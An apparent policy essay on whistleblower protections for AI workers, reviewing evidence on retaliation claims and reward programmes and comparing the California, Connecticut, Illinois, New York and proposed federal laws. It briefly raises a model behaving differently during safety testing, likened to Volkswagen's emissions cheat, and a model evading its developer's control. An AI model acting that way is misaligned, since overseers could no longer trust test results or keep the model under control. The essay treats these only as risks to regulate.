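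An unfounded AI safety report might delay a useful model or take experienced staff away from a more serious problem, and an agency with few technical experts could soon fall behind. But a tester who risks her career has good reason to check her facts first. Stubben and Welch's results also suggest that companies benefit from receiving many reports, even though some must be mistaken.

Keeping records is the better way to find out. Stubben and Welch's data include the outcome of management's review of each report, and AI safety lacks this kind of information. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies publish anonymised figures on the complaints they receive, including their outcomes and how long they take. For AI, separating reports of specific facts from predictions would help, because an agency can confirm or reject a factual report within weeks but may never be able to resolve a prediction.

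### Faults that no employee has noticed

A whistleblower can only report something that someone inside the company knows or suspects. This limit matters less for fraud, because the person committing it knows about it. But a model can have a dangerous ability that none of its developers has discovered, and even strong whistleblower protections would not reveal it.

Katyal describes several cases of faulty or dishonest software, and she doesn't credit an employee with discovering any of them. In Italy, a programmer may have conspired with officials and companies to shorten the yellow phase of traffic lights so that more drivers would run a red one. The unusually high number of tickets made officials suspicious. In New Jersey, a court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose the device's source code. Its detection of catastrophic errors turned out to be disabled, so the device could seem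 to work while running invalid instructions. A DNA-analysis program called STRmix had an error so rare that even its developer had trouble detecting it.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests than on the road, so some people at the company must have known. Katyal points out that the software was proprietary, which shielded it from outside scrutiny for years. An employee who knew could have exposed the deception at any point in that time, while a regulator who ran only the standard test would have seen nothing wrong. AI safety tests could have the same weakness if a model behaves differently during testing.

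Katyal chose these four examples to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often insiders miss software faults. But they show why an AI company needs people who search for faults as well as people who are free to report them. Outside auditors with different methods might find faults that the company's own testers missed. Illinois's AI law includes outside audits.

Outside auditors need more than a summary from the company, however. In the breathalyser case, it took a court order to get the code. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who defended his profession's record by saying that an audit attests to financial statements "based on information that the company itself provides". An AI auditor who sees only the tests the developer chose to share could make the same defence.

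## Do legal protection and rewards make people report?

Legislators can try to get a tester who knows about a dangerous fault to report it, either by making it harder for the company to punish her or by paying her. There is good evidence that people report more when losing their job would hurt them less, and when they could earn more by reporting. But workers who claim legal protection seldom win, and the reward programmes that work are funded by much larger fines than the state AI laws allow.

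### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

The effect of a whistleblower law is hard to measure by comparing places with and without one, because legislators often act after a scandal, when people may already be more willing to complain. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) instead studied large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits give workers less to fear from dismissal, and states rarely raise them with whistleblowers in mind.

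After the increases, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

Another version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, uses this to estimate that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely stopped whistleblowers from losing their jobs. No existing law does that, because the remedies come after the dismissal and many claims fail. The estimate is also based on complaints about workplace hazards, which an inspector can visit and safety rules often cover. Benefits of a few hundred dollars a week would mean little to an engineer who earns $560,000 a year, so for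 her the study is evidence about the fear of losing a job rather than an argument for higher benefits.

Employees also need to believe that somebody will act on what they say. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, point out that many employees don't know about regulators' programmes or doubt that the regulator will investigate. Regulators increasingly issue press releases to address these problems.

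### How often workers win retaliation claims

Few employees won whistleblower claims in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, even though its protection for people who report corporate fraud looked strong. The Act uses the same contributing-factor test as California. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision from those years. Of the 491 employees who complained to OSHA, 361 received a decision and 13 won. Administrative law judges, who hear appeals within the Labor Department, decided 93 cases and found for six employees.

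Later counts are no better. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained agency data showing that, by May 2011, OSHA had found merit in 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211.

State courts could be more favorable to whistleblowers, since state laws are often broader. Modesitt (2013), in *Why Whistleblowers Lose*, collected 34 state-court opinions from the first quarter of 2012 on the substance of a whistleblower's claim. Employers had won 26 of these cases in the lower court, usually because a judge ruled for the company without a trial. Appeal courts upheld 21 of those 26. Modesitt also cites David Oppenheimer's earlier study of California jury verdicts, in which whistleblowers won 63% of the time.

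| Claims | Who decided | Share won by the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, first three years | OSHA | 3.6% (13 of 361) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, first three years | Administrative law judges | 6.5% (6 of 93) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 to May 2011 | OSHA | 1.7% (21 of 1,232) |
| State-law claims, early 2012 | Lower courts and hearing officers | 9% (3 of 34) |
| Whistleblower claims in California | Juries | 63% |

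These rates describe different groups. A worker reaches a jury only if her claim has survived every attempt to dismiss it and the company hasn't settled. The court opinions Modesitt studied come from a commercial database that contains mostly appeals, and a worker with a strong case may have settled before an appeal. Moberly's win rates also leave out settlements. If settlements count as wins, 14.2% of the employees who complained to OSHA won.

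Most of the employees in Moberly's study lost before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. Failure to meet a legal requirement accounted for 66.7% of defeats at OSHA and 95.2% of those before the judges. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline, which Congress has since doubled. Others lost because they worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, or because they had reported fraud in general when the judges required fraud against shareholders. When the judges did consider why the company had punished an employee, the employee won 55.6% of the time. OSHA found for the employee in only 10.7% of such cases, and Moberly thinks it was misapplying the burden of proof.

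The Labor Department's more recent caseload suggests that few people rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA completed 163 cases under the act in fiscal 2018 and 114 in fiscal 2023, while its total across all whistleblower laws rose from 2,924 to 3,649. Outcomes under the other laws are only slightly better than those Moberly found. ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013) reports 405 settlements, 1,665 dismissals and 565 withdrawals in fiscal 2012, so about 15% of these complaints settled.

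OSHA doesn't investigate every complaint. In the first months of the Covid pandemic, workers filed 1,744 retaliation complaints related to the virus, and OSHA opened a case for only 348 of them, according to NELP's *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*. A Labor Department proposal for fiscal 2027 would have another office handle whistleblower laws that don't concern workplace safety and leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about 67% of its current number, according to JD Supra.

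### What a low success rate does

The engineer from the earlier example loses $630,000 in pay when the company fires her, then spends $100,000 on a lawyer. If winning would return all $730,000, a 3.6% chance of winning makes her claim worth about $26,000 on average. That is less than the legal bill, so she would do better not to sue. She needs a chance of nearly 14% to break even. Moberly's combined figure for wins and settlements barely reaches that, and people who settle usually accept less than they asked for. If her chance were 63%, the rate at which whistleblowers won before California juries, the same claim would be worth $460,000.

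None of these averages is a reliable estimate of her own chance of winning. If she files on time and her report clearly falls within the statute, she has already avoided the mistakes that defeated most of the employees Moberly studied. But lawyers who get paid only when they win also look at the averages, and may turn down a good case if employees have usually lost under that law.

A low success rate also makes retaliation cheaper for the company. If it expects to pay $730,000 in one case out of 28, firing a whistleblower costs it an average of about $26,000 in judgments. Legal fees and bad publicity may be stronger deterrents. Moberly cites lawyers who say some employers settle even weak claims to keep them out of the news.

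The estimate of 36.9% more complaints should therefore be reduced substantially. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the share of whistleblowers who recover their losses, a law under which 14% recover them would increase complaints by only about 5%. This calculation is crude because employees may not know the success rate, and some may trust a law more than its record justifies.

But a low win rate alone can't show that a law has failed. If a law deterred companies from firing anyone with a strong case, only weak cases would be left, and nearly all of them would lose. Moberly warns that we can learn little from his results about whether people report more or suffer less retaliation.

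A complaint may also benefit a company's shareholders, even if the employee loses her case and doesn't get her job back. Jaron Wilde compared 317 listed companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies. POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* reports that the companies with complaints had less financial misconduct afterwards. Few of those employees can have won, because OSHA rarely ruled for employees in those years. Perhaps the complaint alone made directors and auditors examine the accounts more closely.

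### How reward programmes work

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Congress passed it in 1863, after suppliers had cheated the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) explains that the whistleblower files the suit in secret so that the Justice Department can investigate without alerting the company. The investigation typically takes about two years. The department then joins about a quarter of cases, and the whistleblower can continue alone if it declines.

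A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower gets 15 to 25% of the recovery if the department joins the suit and 25 to 30% if it doesn't. If a hospital overcharged the government by $2 million, the damages would be $6 million, and an employee whose case the department joined would receive between $900,000 and $1.5 million. Between 1987 and 2018, whistleblowers filed 12,643 of these suits and earned more than $7 billion.

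The SEC has run its own programme since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A whistleblower sends the commission a tip and leaves the case to its lawyers. If the tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, she receives 10 to 30% of what the commission collects. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and that 47 whistleblowers received awards. Those awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, but a typical tipster still shouldn't expect any money.

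### What happened when rewards grew

Dey and colleagues tested whether larger rewards bring more reports. Each US federal appeals court covers a group of states, and three of these courts issued rulings that raised the likely payment to whistleblowers only in their own states. In 1994 one court limited the Justice Department's power to interfere in settlements of cases it had not joined. In 2002 another let whistleblowers recover more than they had first claimed, and in 2007 a third upheld penalties far greater than the government's losses. The researchers used 5,138 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 to compare the courts bound by these rulings with the rest.

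Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits where the rulings had increased rewards. Filings in other areas did not fall, so whistleblowers did not seem to be moving cases from elsewhere. The increase is modest, but the rulings only enlarged rewards that were already generous. A new programme that rewards whistleblowers who previously got nothing might have a larger effect.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales had earlier compared how large corporate frauds came to light in different industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The health-care group is small, however. Employees exposed 17% of all cases, so only about one case in nine can have come from health care. Hospitals and drug companies also employ many people with professional duties to patients, who might speak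 up more often even without a reward. The appeals-court rulings are better evidence because they changed the reward while the industry stayed the same.

Rewards could also deter wrongdoing, but this effect is harder to measure for Dodd-Frank because the law covered listed companies nationwide at once, while they were recovering from a financial crisis and adjusting to other new rules. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee addressed this problem using state false-claims laws, which already exposed some companies to paid whistleblowers. Dey and colleagues cite their work, along with Wilde's, as evidence that whistleblowing deters misreporting. The finding is plausible, but known accounting fraud could also fall because managers got better at hiding it.

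### Do rewards cover what whistleblowers lose?

Dey and colleagues also traced up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act. In more than a third of the complaints, the employees said that the company had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. These people had gone to court, so they are probably not typical. In a 2011 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, which Modesitt cites, 22% of employees who had reported misconduct suffered retaliation.

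The researchers matched the whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age who held similar jobs. Over the following ten years, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Their expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than two decades. The whistleblowers were no more likely to go bankrupt, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in divorce rates.

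This is much more encouraging than the careers of the 17 employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues, but the measure of income is weak. The researchers used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who lost half her salary and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The $140,000, which is three months' pay for the AI engineer, is an average, and most whistleblowers received no reward because fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement.

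### Objections to paying whistleblowers

The additional suits that larger rewards attracted were probably no worse than the usual ones, although the most common worry is that rewards attract false or trivial reports. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards grew, the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which it would hardly do for obviously baseless claims. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. However, the usual suits often fail.

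Someone still has to read all the weak reports. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC has only 30 to 50people to review its tips. They argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. A company that is likely to be fined whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. An agency that can't tell a good AI safety report from a bad one would create this problem even if it received very few bad ones.

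Critics also fear that rewards will lead employees to go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem sooner. In the False Claims Act cases, larger rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally. But the data included only disputes that became lawsuits. They left out problems that managers fixed after an internal report, so they would not show a drop in those reports if employees began preparing claims instead.

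McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* summarises an argument by the accounting researchers Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng that very large rewards can discourage people inside a company from talking to each other. This could delay fixing problems or even reduce reports to outsiders. A manager who thinks a colleague might report the company for a reward may keep that colleague out of meetings, leaving her with less to report. The damage could be worse in AI safety teams than in an accounts department, because they depend on people sharing test results freely.

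A third objection is that a whistleblower who earns a percentage of the money recovered may let the damage grow. If a contractor is cheating the government of $1 million a month, triple damages and a 20% share would add $600,000 to her reward for every month she waits. The False Claims Act discourages this by barring suits that repeat an earlier one, so she risks losing the reward if a colleague files first. This works well when many people know about the fraud, but badly when she is the only one. At least 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but few of them could have earned a reward, so the figure doesn't show whether rewards cause delay.

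Payment might also spoil the moral satisfaction of doing the right thing. Beri and Baker say experiments on this conflict. They mention a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act and could expect a large payment. The whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

### Why percentage rewards fit AI safety laws badly

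The maximum penalties in the state AI laws range from $1 million to $3 million. If a state copied the SEC's percentages, a $1 million penalty would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. Reporting costs the engineer $182,500 on average if her risk of dismissal is one in four. Even at the top rate of 30%, she would need to think her report had a 61% chance of leading to the full penalty to break even. With a $3 million penalty, she would need about a 20% chance, still far better than most SEC tipsters' odds. If the state also copied the SEC's requirement that sanctions exceed $1 million, a penalty of exactly $1 million would earn her nothing.

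The False Claims Act can pay so much more because its recoveries grow with the fraud. In the sample that Dey and colleagues studied, settlements in suits by rank-and-file employees averaged about $17 million, so a 15% share would be about $2.55 million. A state could offer a larger share of a small penalty, but covering the engineer's loss would take 73% of a $1 million penalty. The state couldn't safely offer more than 100%, because an employee and her company could then arrange a violation and split the profit.

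Higher penalties would not solve the whole problem, because a reward set as a percentage of the penalty is paid only if there is a penalty. If a tester's warning leads the company to fix a model before release, the public benefits most, but there may be no violation to fine and so no reward. The tester might earn more by waiting until the company had released the model and broken the law.

Existing programmes can still help when a danger overlaps with fraud. If an employee of a listed AI company can show that it lied to investors about its safety tests, she could take the evidence to the SEC. If the company lied to a federal agency that was buying the model, she might have a case under the False Claims Act. But neither route would reward her for reporting a danger that the company had honestly disclosed.

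### What thirty whistleblowers had in common

Beri and Baker studied what had motivated people who did report. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each of their 30 cases, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the report. They left out motives for which the evidence was thin.

Nearly all of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played some part in eight cases (27%). It could have been the sole motive only for Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. But only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of what people would do if rewards were widely available.

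Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The fear was reasonable, since between 57 and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least four people received death threats. Only four had sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker suspect that the number who sought anonymity is low partly because of their sources, since anonymous people seldom become famous.

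Everyone in the sample eventually spoke up, so it can't show whether fear keeps people quiet. Researchers would need to compare these whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and said nothing. If 43% of the silent colleagues had also feared retaliation, fear would not explain the difference between the two groups, but if 90% had, it would explain a great deal. Beri and Baker looked for information about these colleagues but found too little to publish. The sample also has only 30 cases, so each one changes a percentage by more than three points.

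Their recommendations for an AI whistleblower office therefore rest partly on other research. They want rewards like the SEC's, perhaps with a higher percentage, and sanctions large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law. They would also ban retaliation, let people report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website, and offer witness protection to anyone threatened with violence. The office would need enough staff to handle its tips, and would use press releases and compulsory training to address the lack of awareness that Heese and Leonelli describe.

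Beri and Baker also propose a body that would help employees work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the law. No study has tested such a body for AI, but it would address a problem that appears throughout Moberly's cases, in which many employees learned only after losing their jobs that the law did not cover their employer or their complaint. An adviser could have told them this before they reported.

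## What do the state AI laws and the federal bill protect?

California's AI law has applied since 1 January 2026 and Connecticut's since 1 October, and those of Illinois and New York take effect on 1 January 2027. All four apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties fall on "large" developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The laws differ considerably on who may report and about what. In Illinois and New York, employees get most of their protection from whistleblower laws that apply to every industry.

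### California's two tiers

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mostly about disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

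Because these are legal duties, any employee who reports a breach of them can rely on section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's main success. Before 2026, someone who saw her company release a model in breach of its own safety policy might have had nothing illegal to report. Now, if a large developer's framework promises outside tests before each release and managers skip them, even a recruiter who learns of it can report it to a government agency or her boss under section 1102.5.

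Far fewer people are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw (2026) reproduces, limits this protection to a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

The definitions, also on FindLaw, set a high bar. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

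- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that the definition would not cover a cyberattack directed by a person, however many people it harmed, or hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from information that is already public in much the same form.

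Section 1107.1 would protect the tester in the earlier weapons example if she is a covered employee and takes her results to the attorney general, even if the release broke no law.

It is unclear how many people the definition covers. It applies to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One such incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property, so LawAI thinks a court could include everybody who works on information security. A narrower reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks.

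An employee may not know whether her company is a frontier developer, because companies don't always publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, though the list has probably grown since.

The law protects an employee who speaks up about a danger she has reasonable cause to believe exists. She is protected even if nobody has been hurt yet or she turns out to be wrong. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the law's history, reports that it protects employees only after somebody has been hurt or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. The text doesn't support that. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that term determines which jobs are covered and which events a company must report.

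### Where a California employee can take a report

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The section doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list.

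The Office of Emergency Services isn't on it either, although companies must send their incident reports there. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, so an employee could tell that office about a breach of the law. But section 1107.1 would not protect her if she told the office about a danger that broke no law.

The section also restricts contracts, which section 1102.5 does not mention. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports or a report that section 1102.5 protects. The new section does not give other employees this protection.

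Large developers must give covered employees an internal way to report anonymously. They must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for a manager to hide a complaint from the board.

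An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that someone who used the process properly, on a sincere but poorly founded belief, would have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company discovered her name and punished her. The section doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

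All frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either keep a notice posted in every workplace, give it to new staff and periodically send it to remote workers, or send everyone a written notice each year and make sure each person acknowledges it. Either way, the company has to decide whom to notify, which may give an employee an early sign of whether it considers her covered.

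### How the California bill narrowed

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to the Public Press, the bill would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. Newsom then commissioned the expert study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025.

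The Public Press says the experts recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The experts were a little more guarded in their report, where they also mentioned that developers might need extra reporting channels if the law covered contractors.

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted the new protection to covered employees, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. By then it had also lost other provisions, including outside audits, and its maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

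The public record doesn't show who asked for the changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic, which later supported the bill, had provided "technical assistance". The state Senate released letters from interested groups but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

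Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. AI companies had told Wiener's team that they feared for their trade secrets and reputations. Gandhi argued that if too many people could claim protection, many more might use it unfairly. He said the sponsors wanted to protect the public while taking those concerns seriously.

Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. This protection was new for AI employees in California, but other American laws already offered it to workers in other industries. The Public Press found that federal statutes for aviation, cars and railways protect people who report safety hazards, including contractors. California's health care law protects workers who report unsafe conditions, whether or not those conditions break a rule.

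Some early supporters were unhappy with the final text. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower scope "concerning".

### What Connecticut copied and changed

Connecticut's whistleblower rules are a few pages in a much longer law about chatbots, social media and automated hiring. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), usually called SB 5, uses California's thresholds and nearly the same definition of a covered employee. Its wording differs from California's in ways that could decide a case, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the two states' protections as comparable.

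California forbids a developer to retaliate against an employee for reporting, while Connecticut forbids it to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows such retaliation. A manager who fires someone for reporting may not have applied any rule or policy, so Connecticut's law might not cover the dismissal. The state's attorney general could argue that the dismissal itself amounted to a policy, but the employee could not count on that argument succeeding.

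Connecticut's law also doesn't specify who may receive a covered employee's report about catastrophic risk. California's list of permitted recipients includes the employee's superiors and any covered colleagues who can investigate. Connecticut's text mentions the same people, but only as those who may not punish her. A court could read the law as protecting reports to anyone, or only reports inside the company. If the tester in the weapons example worked in Connecticut, she would not know whether she could safely go to the attorney general.

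Connecticut's law also defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than California's. An earlier draft from the General Assembly included a model that evades the control of its developer or user, as California's law does, but the enacted text leaves this out. It still covers employees who work on loss of control. The law could therefore cover someone whose job is to stop models from escaping without covering the danger she works on, unless that danger also involves a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes.

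By 1 January 2027, large developers in Connecticut must set up an anonymous internal reporting process like California's. They must give "reasonable" updates, where California requires monthly ones, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The attorney general enforces these rules, and the section doesn't give employees a right to sue.

Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, already protects an employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a public body, and it lets her sue her employer. But unlike California and Illinois, Connecticut does not require AI companies to publish a framework or report incidents, so its employees have fewer breaches to report.

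### Can an employee in Illinois sue?

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill passed with votes from both parties and the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's almost word for word, including the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. California already requires both, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* presents them as improvements on California's law.

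Illinois added its emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Developers must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they publish. An employee who knows that her company misled its auditor may therefore have a breach to report that doesn't exist under California law.

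The Illinois law's duty to follow a published framework also starts only in 2028. A developer that ignores its framework in 2027 won't violate that duty, but it will violate the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

Illinois's law could also cover fewer employees than California's, because it counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the access leads to death or bodily injury. LawAI's argument that California's law covers security staff relies on that law's mention of property damage, which Illinois left out.

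The bigger difference is that California's section lets an employee sue over retaliation, while Illinois omitted those clauses and stated that nothing in the Act creates "a private right of action". Retaliation is also missing from the Act's list of offences that carry a civil penalty. Taken alone, Illinois's AI law would forbid a company to fire a whistleblower but give her no way to enforce the ban.

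Illinois's general Whistleblower Act largely fills this gap. It already protects employees who report dangers or breaches of law in good faith to a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member. SB 315 added a clause to the Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing a violation of the new AI law. Section 30 of the Act lets employees sue.

The AI law's disclaimer probably doesn't block such a suit, though a company might argue that it does. The disclaimer concerns violations of the AI law, and the employee would be suing under a different law. The AI law also expressly preserves rights under the Whistleblower Act.

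The older Act is more useful for most employees because it has no threshold of 50 people and no special category of covered employee. Illinois, like New York, does not limit protection to reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as an exception.

The new clause in the Whistleblower Act protects an employee who discloses a violation of the AI law, but unlike the Act's main provisions, it doesn't specify who may receive the report. An employee could argue that it covers a disclosure to a newspaper. That would go well beyond California's law, and a court might hesitate to read so much into an omission. The clause also refers to disclosing "any violation" in good faith, so a company could argue that it applies only if a violation actually occurred.

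Illinois legislators also seem to have made a drafting error on confidentiality. They exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30 of the AI law, while the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A judge would probably see what they meant, but correcting the reference would make it more certain that an employee's report stays confidential.

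### New York's older and broader law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The legislature passed its own version in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that the changes brought it close to California's law. New York did not adopt California's covered-employee rules, so its AI workers rely on Labor Law section 740.

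Section 740 protects a worker who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an employer's practice that she reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She may go to a supervisor or a public body, such as a regulator, law enforcement agency, court or member of Congress. Until an amendment took effect in January 2022, she had to show that her employer had actually broken the law.

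The New York law also covers former employees, and individual contractors who have no employees of their own. LawAI contrasts it with SB 53 on contractors and on how large the danger must be, since a serious threat to even one person can be enough in New York. A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue.

In return, she usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, if she reasonably fears that her superiors would destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act. California's law has no such requirement. Telling her employer first could be risky for an AI tester, because if an investigator calls a month later, the company will know who probably complained.

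New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has asked AI workers to use these rights. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes an alert of 17 September that invited reports of unsafe practices and possible breaches of state or federal law, including data-security and hacking laws. The alert directed workers to her office's secure portal, where they can report anonymously. It did not identify a company or an investigation. James said her office was monitoring cybersecurity, economic and other safety risks from AI.

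The alert tells employees that someone wants to hear from them, which many doubt, though it adds no legal protection. James has since set up an AI enforcement unit that could act on what they send. She announced it on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by 1 January, when the RAISE Act takes effect.

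### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, would protect AI workers in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The House has a companion bill, H.R.3460.

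According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let a foreign entity steal or otherwise obtain the technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

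That last phrase refers to the company's failure to respond to a danger, so it is slightly narrower than supporters often suggest when they say the bill protects anyone who reports a danger. An employee who calls a regulator the day after she discovers a danger might have to explain what her employer had failed to do. She would have a stronger claim if she had told her managers and they had decided to release the model anyway.

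Workers could report to company managers, regulators, law enforcement, or any member or committee of Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could later sue in federal court. Her employer could not require her to waive these rights in a contract or to take the dispute to private arbitration (National Whistleblower Center).

Congress has been slow to act on the federal bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but the amendment was still pending when they wrote in August. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,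 Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Another federal proposal could weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It appears to be the draft that Sayidali and colleagues call the Great American AI Act, which contains its own whistleblower protections. If Congress overrode state laws on AI, those that single out AI developers would be most at risk. New York's section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act would probably be safer because they apply to all employers.

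In December 2025, President Donald Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI regulations in court. By July 2026 it had not challenged California's or New York's frontier AI laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which thinks Illinois's law may be more open to challenge because it requires audits.

### Other states, and how much employees use these laws

Utah legislators introduced an AI bill, HB 286, in 2026, but it doesn't seem to have become law. KPMG's comparison, updated in August, lists only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI safety laws. Wilson Sonsini mentions only one other state, Connecticut, as having copied California's whistleblower rules. In September, Newsom signed two more California laws, which set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. LawAI had criticised SB 53 for not protecting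 outside evaluators from retaliation.

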